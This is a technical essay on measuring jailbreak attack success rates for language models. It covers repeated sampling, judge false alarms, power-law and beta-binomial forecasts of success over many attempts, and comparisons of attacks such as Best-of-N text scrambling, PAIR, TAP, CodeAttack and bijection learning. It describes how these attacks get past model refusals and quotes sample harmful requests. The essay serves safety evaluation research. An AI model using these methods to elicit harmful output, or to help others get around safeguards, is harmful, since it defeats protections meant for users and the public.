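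The test set seems to have been very small. The text mentions ten prompts, but the confidence interval formula uses 1,000. With ten prompts, a single changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Nearly all the published percentages are even numbers, which fits ten prompts run with five seeds each. The size of the drops is therefore uncertain, although it is clear enough that verdicts from a judge at a nonzero temperature are unstable.

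In a side experiment, two commercial models each received 20 harmless prompts, ten times per prompt, at temperature zero. The ten responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a commercial system will give the same response twice.

### Repeating ordinary tasks

The same instability affects AI agents doing ordinary work. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks included 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other 26 were airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST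 AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives 14 models for an earlier version of the study.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation would come from sources such as rounding in parallel computation or the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't allow this, so the researchers ran them at their default settings.

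Every model had fairly low outcome consistency, the measure based on (2p − 1)². Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, so any-of-k rates were higher than all-of-k rates. Newer models were more accurate but not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

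With only five runs per task, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task has a true score of 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and chance will often produce four or five successes, or one or none. For an agent with p = 0.8 on every task, the true score is 0.36 and the expected score is about 0.49. This bias raises scores, so it doesn't explain the low consistency in the study.

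On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, agents' consistency tended to rise or fall steadily from one level to the next. Rabanser and colleagues had thought it might be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always succeed at easy tasks and nearly always fail at very hard ones. The steady trend would occur if each model's chance of success, p, covered only part of the range from 0 to 1 across the three levels. As tasks get harder, a strong model's p may fall from near 1 to near 0.5, while a weaker model's falls from 0.5 towards 0.

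A task can also fail every time because the test is wrong. An earlier audit of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. An agent that handles such a task correctly is marked as failing on every run, so repeating the task can't show whether the test is faulty or the agent can't do it. When the researchers used only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose in every case, but consistency did not reliably improve.

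The study is also limited to two benchmarks and one agent program for each. The Princeton researchers nonetheless argue in their comment to NIST that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of agent evaluations. The draft guidance had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### False alarms accumulate

The main objection to experiments with thousands of attempts is that the judge may be wrong. The expected ASR is TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where a is the true averaged success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. With an FPR of 1%, an attack that never works has an expected ASR of only 1% in a one-attempt test. But the share of prompts with at least one apparent success grows with the number of independent attempts, from 39.5% after 50 in the earlier example to 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.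 With 10,000 attempts, an FPR of 1 in 10,000 is enough to produce 63%.

Missed successes matter less in an any-of-k count, because a prompt that succeeds several times needs only one of those successes to be recognised. In an all-of-k count, false alarms rarely produce a false success, because all k verdicts must be positive, but a single miss removes a real success. For example, a judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, independently on each call, will label it harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

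Real judges make errors often enough for this to matter. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judging methods against human labels for 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. Humans labeled 48 of the responses as successes and the other 992 as failures. The last column of the table below applies each judge's false-positive rate to a hypothetical test in which no response is harmful and errors are independent.

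| Judge | Real successes recognised, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Apparent any-of-100 rate with no real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 41 | 27 (2.7%) | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 (2.0%) | 87% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 (0.6%) | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 (4.5%) | 99% |

OpenAI Moderation, a service for flagging harmful text, counted 58 successes, for an ASR of 5.6%. This is close to the 4.6% from the human labels, but only 13 of the 58 were real. A judge can therefore get the average nearly right while being wrong about most of the responses it flags.

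The percentages in the last column are probably too high for a real test, because errors tend to cluster. The eight judges' disagreements all fell on 112 of the 1,040 responses. If some prompts produce most of the false alarms, fewer prompts will have at least one, for the same reason that an unequal p lowers the any-of-k rate. The 63% above is the most that an average FPR of 1% can produce in 100 independent attempts.

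Nguyen and colleagues show how far judges can diverge on a real repeated-sampling test. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main benchmark, with one response per request, none of the three judges had counted a single success for this model. With 100 responses per request, the share with at least one apparent success was:

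- 100% by word matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase
- 80% by a trained classifier
- 50% by the language model Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions

The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. In an informal manual check, one person found a real success for about 42% of the requests and largely agreed with Qwen3-30B about the cases it had counted as successes. That person had no written criteria, and Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the Qwen3-30B judge independently. If the 42% figure is roughly right, more than half of the successes under word matching were spurious, but repetition still produced harmful answers to about 21 requests that had seemed safe on the first try.

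False alarms could also affect the results of Angell and colleagues, since with 10,000 responses per request, even a very small error rate would produce some. The judge flagged at least one harmful response from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests. If all of those were false alarms, independent and spread evenly over requests, the judge's false-positive rate on that model's responses would be about 2 in 100,000. The rate would have to be nearly seven times as high to produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way. Judge error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the models, unless the judge is much less accurate on one model's responses than on the other's.

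A judge's error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response for a harmful one when it came from Claude 2.1, but rarely did so with other models. They also work through a case in which the comparison is unfair even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems. The two systems are equally vulnerable, with a = 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the other, the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%.

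### Correcting for a faulty judge

Setting the judge's temperature to zero or asking for several verdicts reduces random errors, but neither corrects a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its average success rate over three models was 96.0% when judged by word matching and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B. They read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Word matching would count these as successes every time because they contain no refusal.

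Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the average. Solving the formula above for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The error rates are hard to know. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a HarmBench classifier with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and its precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) was 83.5%. Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by precision as a simple correction. This works for a judge whose errors are mostly false alarms, but it can't restore successes that the judge missed. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 81% to 94% but flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses.

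Precision also depends on how many of the responses are harmful. About 45% of Gao's responses were harmful, and the published figures imply that the classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) was about 16%. On a model that gives harmful responses only 5% of the time, the same error rates would produce an ASR of about 20% and a precision of 24%. Multiplying that ASR by the published precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula for a gives the correct 5%, but if the FPR were 18% instead of 16%, the answer would be about half that.

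Error rates do not carry over well from one test to another. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier recognised just over half of the real successes and had a false-positive rate of 0.6%, compared with about 16% in Gao's data. Evaluators therefore need human labels for a sample of responses from their own test, with a separate sample for each model and attack they want to compare.

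For any-of-k rates, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several responses that the judge flags as harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response had an independent 50% chance of being truly harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 97% of the time. Best-of-N, an attack that sends many random variations of a request and stops when one works, had the highest reported rate in one comparison but the lowest after a correction for precision. Its many attempts give the judge many chances to make a mistake.

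The 97% assumes that precision is the same for every request, but it may vary. If the model never complies with a request, all five flagged responses are false alarms, whereas if it often complies, the first is probably genuine. A person therefore has to read the responses flagged as successes, which is far less work than labelling every response. To find successes that the judge missed, the reader would also have to check a random sample of the rejected responses.

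## How success grows with repeated attempts

The growth of the any-of-k rate depends mostly on how many prompts have a very small p. An evaluator who knows roughly how p is distributed can therefore use a hundred attempts per prompt to forecast the rate at a thousand. The forecast is least reliable for prompts that never succeeded in the test, because their p could be small or zero.

### A slow rise that looks like a puzzle

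Much of the evidence comes from one experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attempt used a new version of the request, with letters scrambled, capitals switched and characters changed at random. Attempts continued until a judge flagged a harmful response or the total reached 10,000, and people then reviewed the flagged responses. The attack eventually succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with each unaltered request had succeeded on 0.6% of them for Claude and none for Gemini.

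With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the attack using random changes succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for repeating the plain request 500 times. But a version that had worked once produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again. A request's p in this experiment is therefore an average over random versions as well as over responses.

The any-of-k rates followed a regular curve,

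−log(any-of-k rate) ≈ a × k^(−b),

which is a power law in the number of attempts. For GPT-4o, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a = 3.64 and b = 0.395. These values give a rate of about 3% for one attempt, 55% for 100 and 91% for 10,000, and Hughes and colleagues had observed 50% and 89% for the last two. When the rate is high, its negative logarithm is nearly equal to the shortfall, meaning the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded. At a rate of 90%, for example, the two are 0.105 and 0.1.

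Puzzlingly, no single prompt follows this power law. The chance that k independent attempts on one prompt all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. With p = 0.05, it halves about every 14 attempts and drops below 1% after 90. Under a power law with b = 0.395, the number of attempts has to grow almost sixfold each time to halve the shortfall. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the prompts one by one and found the exponential curves that the formula predicts, while only the average over prompts followed a power law.

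### Where the power law comes from

Prompts with a high p tend to succeed early, which leaves harder prompts on average, so the next hundred attempts reduce the shortfall by less than the previous hundred did. After k attempts, nearly all prompts with p far above 1/k have succeeded, and most prompts with p far below 1/k have not. The shortfall is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/k, and how it shrinks as k grows depends on how p is distributed near zero.

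To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of p, so that the area under f between two values is the share of prompts in that range. The shortfall after k attempts is

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p from 0 to 1.

Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is small. If b = 1 the density is flat near zero, and if b is below 1 it climbs steeply. For large k only small values of p matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

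S(k) ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), with u from 0 to infinity.

The last integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which does not depend on k. Averaging the exponential curves therefore gives a power law, with an exponent determined by the density of p near zero. As a check, if p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the exact shortfall is 1/(k + 1).

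Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse: if the shortfall follows a power law with exponent b for large k, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). Both results concern a continuous density, but a real test set has finitely many prompts. Once k is well beyond 1/p for the prompt with the smallest nonzero p, the remaining shortfall falls exponentially. A power law fitted to 159 prompts therefore describes a middle range of k, though that range may cover every number of attempts anyone will make.

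### The fits to mathematics problems and jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two sets of data. The first set came from Brown and colleagues, who had drawn 10,000 attempts from each of several Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 128 competition math problems from MATH. The second came from the 159 HarmBench requests. In both sets, the observed success rates per prompt piled up near zero, as predicted, and a standard family of curves fit them well.

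The exponent b rose with model size on the mathematics problems, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. For the jailbreaks, it ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. The fits also needed an upper limit on p, often as low as 0.01 or 0.1. With such a limit, even the easiest prompts fail on most attempts, so these data are very different from set B, where each prompt either always works or never does.

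The jailbreak data are weaker than the mathematics data because Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once an attempt succeeded. Estimating p as one success divided by the number of attempts therefore overestimates it on average, since an early lucky success ends the run. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the average estimate would be about 0.047. Hughes and colleagues also drew their attempts in batches of 60, which complicates the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this sampling is why their two methods of estimating b agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics, and they suggest using a model designed for runs that stop at a success.

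Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the pattern, with an any-of-k rate that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so no group of requests with a tiny p slowed the average's rise. Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate for what appears to be the same model, after people rejected some of the judge's verdicts, so the two papers seem to count successes differently.

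*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) reports a replication on Llama 3 8B. Researchers generated 5,000 random versions of each of the 159 requests, and an automatic judge counted 26,946 successes in 795,000 attempts, an average of 3.4%. If every request had a p of 3.4%, about 97% of them would succeed within 100 attempts and nearly all within 200, so the low average is consistent with the fast rise.

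Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that p piles up near zero in this way because people who build benchmarks deliberately include a spread of difficulty, or because researchers pay more attention to data that show a striking pattern. Either explanation would make the exponent b depend partly on the test set, so a value from HarmBench may not apply to another collection of requests.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

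Hughes and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the distribution of p instead. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

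p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

The mean is α/(α + β). Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so α plays the part of b in the power law. If each prompt's p comes from this distribution and the evaluator then makes t independent attempts on it, the number of successes X follows the beta-binomial distribution,

P(X = x) = (t choose x) × B(x + α, t − x + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. For N prompts with success counts X_1 to X_N, SABER picks the α and β that maximise the log-likelihood,

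Σ log B(X_i + α, t − X_i + β) − N × log B(α, β).

This treats a prompt with no success in 100 attempts as evidence of a small p, without fixing it at zero. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the beta distribution gives the shortfall:

S(k) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)) ≈ (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × k^(−α).

An evaluator could put the fitted α and β straight into this formula. The version that usually worked best for Feng and colleagues takes only α from the fit and anchors the curve to the any-of-t rate measured in the test:

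any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-t rate) × (t/k)^α.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the averaged success rate is 9%, but p is below 1% on about 30% of prompts and below 0.1% on about 12%. The any-of-10 rate is about 41%, compared with 61% if every prompt had p = 9%, which is another case of Jensen's inequality. After 100 attempts, the any-of-100 rate is still 26.4 percentage points short of 100%. Multiplying this shortfall by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, gives a shortfall of 10.5 points after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is 89.5%. The exact formula gives 89.4%. About a tenth of the prompts therefore have no success in 1,000 attempts, even though the averaged success rate is more than twice the 3.4% for Llama 3 8B.

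Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests in all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were the random text changes of Hughes and colleagues; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings of text that weaken a refusal; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests using various strategies. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of them at random, used those to forecast the any-of-1,000 rate, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data.

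The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors the paper lists average 1.66.) The simpler method is easy to beat because it puts each prompt's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts is therefore treated as if it will never succeed. But a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

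SABER's largest error was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, so a cautious evaluator would not treat the forecast as an upper limit on risk. With 40 prompts, the average error was still only 2.9 points. All these forecasts are for more attempts with the same attack on the same kind of prompts, and forecasting rare failures on new prompts is a separate problem.

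### A small α means slow growth

In Feng and colleagues' formula, the shortfall after k attempts is proportional to k^(−α), so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. When α is small, the shortfall falls slowly because many prompts have p close to zero. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly with the number of attempts when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

Their results agree with the formula. The table compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, both scored by the HarmBench classifier. The mean of p, the share of prompts with p near zero, and the increase in attempts needed to halve the failure rate are calculated from the fitted values of α and β. The last row is a measured rate.

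| | ADV-LLM | Random text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α and β | 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 2.14 |
| Mean of p | 27% | 15% |
| Prompts with p below 0.1% | 26% | 11% |
| Increase in attempts to halve the shortfall | 76 times | 6.5 times |
| Any-of-1,000 rate | 75% | 93% |

ADV-LLM succeeds more often than the random changes on a single attempt. The random changes have overtaken it by 15 attempts and are far ahead by 1,000. ADV-LLM is closer to set B. It nearly always works on many prompts and almost never works on many others, and extra attempts add little for either group.

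More attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. With random text changes and the same judge, the fitted mean of p is about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks safer on a single attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the attack has succeeded on 98% of requests for Llama and 93% for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama's fitted α is 0.81, so few of its prompts have a p near zero.

### Prompts that may never succeed

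A beta distribution has no mass at exactly zero, so under this model every prompt has some chance of success and the fitted curve approaches 100% as k grows. In a real system, some requests may be immune to a given attack, perhaps because a fixed filter blocks them regardless of wording. If a share π of prompts has p = 0, the any-of-k rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of their model in which p is zero with probability π and otherwise follows a beta distribution, but they don't use it in their main forecasts.

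100 attempts per prompt may not be enough to determine which version is right. The last two columns below show a beta distribution without immune prompts and a mixture in which 10% of prompts are immune and the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.55 and β = 4.9.

| Attempts per prompt | Every p equal | Beta(0.4, 4) | 10% immune, rest Beta(0.55, 4.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
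| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% | 88.7% |

In a test of 159 prompts, the two right-hand columns differ by about two prompts after ten attempts and by less than one after 100. Differences that small easily arise by chance. After 10,000 attempts the gap is about 11 prompts, but an evaluator who can run that many attempts doesn't need a forecast. Under the first model, the safeguard can only delay an attacker, while under the second it permanently protects a tenth of the requests.

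Feng and colleagues checked whether the beta distribution fits their data. It passed their statistical tests in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They suggest that the poorer fits come from an excess of prompts with success rates near zero or one. The forecasts were still good in the two combinations that failed, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points. But passing such a test with 159 prompts is weak evidence that the distribution fits where it matters most, at very small p. The test can only use the success counts, and prompts with a very small p tend to have the same count of zero.

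A plateau in the success rate does not prove that some requests are immune to repeated attempts either. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* flattened at large numbers of attempts, and Hughes and colleagues traced the flattening to their own procedure. When the judge wrongly marked an attempt as successful, the run on that request stopped. A person later changed the verdict to a failure, but nobody resumed the run, so the request counted as unbroken although the next attempt might have succeeded.

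False alarms can also hide a real plateau, because they give even an immune prompt a p above zero according to the judge.

### From a power law to an exponential

Halder and colleagues bring these cases under one formula. They work with the probability of a safe response, 1 − p, and ask how high it gets across prompts. Let e^(−m) be its highest value, so m = 0 means that some prompts are perfectly safe or come as close to it as one likes. Let the share of prompts within a small relative distance ε of that highest value be c × ε^v. Then for large k the shortfall is approximately

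c × Γ(v + 1) × e^(−mk) × k^(−v).

When m = 0 and v is above zero, the exponential factor disappears and the shortfall follows a power law with v in place of b. When m is above zero, even the safest prompt can fail, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, if the safest prompt has p = 0.1, the shortfall is below 1% after 44 attempts, however the other prompts are distributed. When m and v are both zero, a share c of the prompts is immune and the shortfall levels off at c.

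An attack can change how a model's any-of-k rate grows with k. Halder and colleagues sent requests from AdvBench to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Without an attack, most prompts had a probability of a safe response close to 1. After they added strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the highest probabilities were around 0.9, and the any-of-k rate rose much faster than a power law. A stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack. The same explanation would fit Llama 3 8B in the Best-of-N data, where the attack may have left no request with a success probability p near zero.

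Part of the exponential rise may come from false alarms, since the judge was another small model, Mistral-7B, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. For false alarms alone to produce a floor of 0.1, the judge would have to mark a tenth of the safe responses as unsafe on every prompt. It marked very few that way when there was no attack, though it may make more mistakes on the odd responses that attack strings can produce.

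Halder and colleagues also build a theoretical model from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many competing low-energy states. A magnetic field represents the attack, and a weak field produces a power law while a strong one produces an exponential. They report good qualitative agreement with experiments on several language models. One mechanism can therefore generate both kinds of growth, but the formula above does not depend on that mechanism, and others could produce the same distributions of p.

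An exponent fitted to one attack on a model does not carry over to a stronger attack on the same model, because the stronger attack may shift the whole distribution of per-prompt success rates away from zero. A forecast based on the weaker attack would then greatly underestimate how often the stronger one succeeds.

### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of attempts

Crossing curves are another reason to compare attacks at equal numbers of attempts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-ran eleven published attacks under a common limit on target calls (responses from the model under attack). An attack stops on a request when it first succeeds or reaches the limit. They used 200 HarmBench requests, five models and up to 100 calls per request, with LlamaGuard4 as the judge.

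On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a second model to search through a tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random text changes. Within 100 calls, the random changes did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for TAP. He et al. therefore recommend publishing the success rate at every number of calls up to the limit.

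The full curve also shows when an attack has no new prompts left to try. CodeAttack hides a request in a programming task using eight fixed templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, one template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call, and all eight together reached 95.5%. He and colleagues send each template once at temperature zero, so the curve is flat after the eighth call. This plateau reflects the limits of the attack and is not evidence that other attacks would fail on the remaining requests.

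Counting target calls leaves out the calls an attack makes to other models. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite a request and embed it in a scenario, needed an average of 3.9 target calls and succeeded on 98.7% of requests across the five models. But it may call its rewriting model many times before it sends anything to the target, whereas random text changes need no second model. He and colleagues count these attacker calls separately. They prefer target calls as the main limit because every attack needs them, an outsider can count them, and providers restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. Total computation is hard to estimate for a commercial model whose size is secret. The case for target calls is weaker when the attacker has a copy of an open model and faces no rate limits or suspensions.

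The beta-binomial model is a reasonable approximation for random text changes, where each attempt on a prompt is an independent draw with the same chance of success p. An adaptive attack such as TAP has no fixed p, even if it makes the same number of calls, because it uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. An evaluator who wants its any-of-100 rate therefore has to run it for 100 calls rather than extrapolate from fewer.

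## Experiments that vary the attack, the wording or the category

Repeated attempts show how much outcomes vary when the attack, its settings and the wording all stay the same. Other experiments change one of these, or sort the requests by type, and compare the averages. Each average is a conditional success rate, meaning it covers only some of the cases. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what stayed the same across attempts and what varied.

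| Success rate given | Fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| An attack setting | The attack and its setting | All prompts in the test, and responses |
| A wording | The exact text | Responses |
| A harm category | The category and the attack | Prompts in that category, and responses |
| What an attacker knows | The attack and the attacker's information | Prompts that fit the information, and responses |

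The overall average is a weighted mean of the conditional rates, so an average of 20% could come from one small category at 90% and several others at 2.5%.

### Changing the settings of an attack

Most jailbreaks have settings that the attacker must choose, such as a template or the number of examples to include. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a success rate for one setting leaves out how typical it is and how many more prompts the other settings would reach. They propose two measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the mean over all the settings tested:

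VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if every setting does equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many settings works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of prompts on which at least one of the tested settings succeeded.

An experiment used two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, with one run per request at each setting and the HarmBench classifier as judge. One attack was PAIR, in which a model rewrites the request using one of three templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. After three rounds of rewriting against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%.

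The other attack, bijection learning, uses worked examples to teach the model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings, combining six levels of scrambling with six numbers of examples. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average across settings was 16%, for a VSM of 0.80. Every one of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting.

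The best setting also depends on the model. With no letters scrambled, one worked example gave the highest rate of any setting on Mistral-7B but only 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, where two examples gave 17%.

VSM depends a lot on which settings the researchers include. At five of the six scrambling levels, the code changes some or all of the letters, and Mistral-7B rarely gave a harmful answer to such requests. At the sixth, all 26 letters stay the same, so the request appears in ordinary English after the examples. The best settings on all three models tested were at this level. With only the six settings at this level included, the mean on Mistral-7B rises to 66% and VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19, although the attack hasn't changed. The VSM of 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral-7B includes runs of one and two rounds as separate settings. Among the three-round runs alone it is 0.14, so most of the 0.425 comes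 from giving some runs fewer rounds. Readers therefore need the list of settings to interpret a VSM, and Maple and colleagues also ask researchers to publish that list.

### Thirty-six settings are also thirty-six attempts

Maple and colleagues conclude from the gap between the best setting and the union that the settings are complementary, each succeeding on prompts that others miss. But the union also allows 36 attempts at each prompt. If all 36 settings were identical, UC would equal the any-of-36 rate, which exceeds the one-attempt rate whenever any prompt in the set has a p strictly between 0 and 1. Chouldechova and colleagues note the same equivalence for attacks that try several transformations of a prompt.

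The proper control is to run the best setting 36 times on each request, at the same temperature. The paper doesn't include this control, which would take 3,600 responses per model, as many as the original experiment. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends a related control, which sends the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, to separate the effect of extra chances from the effect of changing the prompt. For bijection learning, this second control would also show whether the worked examples have any effect when the code leaves the text unchanged.

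The published rates do allow a weaker check. Suppose each setting's successes fell on the requests at random, independently of the other settings. The expected union would then be

1 − (1 − ASR_1) × (1 − ASR_2) × … × (1 − ASR_V)

for V settings. If the settings really were complementary, with each tending to succeed where the others fail, the observed union would be higher than this. If some requests are weak under most settings and others strong under most, it would be lower.

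| Attack and model | Best setting | Observed union | Union if successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, three rounds, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| PAIR, three rounds, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 64% |

No union is clearly above the value expected if successes were unrelated, and the union for Llama-3.1-8B is far below it. With one or two rounds of PAIR, the observed unions are also slightly lower than the formula gives, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the same requests tend to succeed under many settings. This is evidence that p varies between prompts, but not that the settings complement one another.

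These experiments lack a control that repeats a single template or setting. Three runs of PAIR's best template on Mistral-7B could succeed at least once on anywhere from 69% of requests, if each request always gave the same result, to 97%, if every request had p = 0.69. The three templates together succeeded on 88%, which is inside that range, so they may have done better or worse than one template used three times. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, suppose the 19 requests that failed at the best setting each had p = 0.1 there. Another 35 attempts at that same setting would succeed at least once on about 18 or 19 of them, bringing the total close to 100%.

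Maple and colleagues are still right that the best single rate understates what a persistent attacker can do, and UC fairly describes an attacker who tries every setting once. Developers can also use UC to identify which requests need attention, but not to determine whether fixing one setting would leave the others dangerous.

### Rewording a request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has better evidence that changing the prompt matters in itself. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without asking it to make them more effective. (Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four other requests, on biological hazards.) They estimated the probability of a harmful response to each wording. To do this without millions of samples, they sampled from a version of the tested model altered to refuse less, and weighted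 each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it.

The probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with a paraphrase that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". For Phi-4, the same change raised the estimate from about one in a million to 0.19. An estimate as low as one in a million is hard to verify, since even 10,000 ordinary responses would usually contain no harmful one.

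Angell and colleagues also checked the paraphrases by ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated probability.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in 100: original | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Both columns use the same number of responses, so extra attempts can't explain the difference, though they might for the 36 settings. The responses were also newly sampled, so a paraphrase that looked bad by luck in the first estimate would tend to look ordinary here. But the comparison is between one original and the worst of 25, and a typical paraphrase would presumably raise the rate by less.

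Some paraphrases also changed the meaning a little. In one original, the user asked how to confront a neighbour over parking and beat him up without getting caught, and the paraphrase left out the beating. Another paraphrase left out the user's remark that a credit card dispute was a way to trick a shop. A model might reasonably answer these milder versions more often. Angell and colleagues, however, consider the paraphrases generally equivalent to the originals, and in the xenophobia example the two versions are much the same request.

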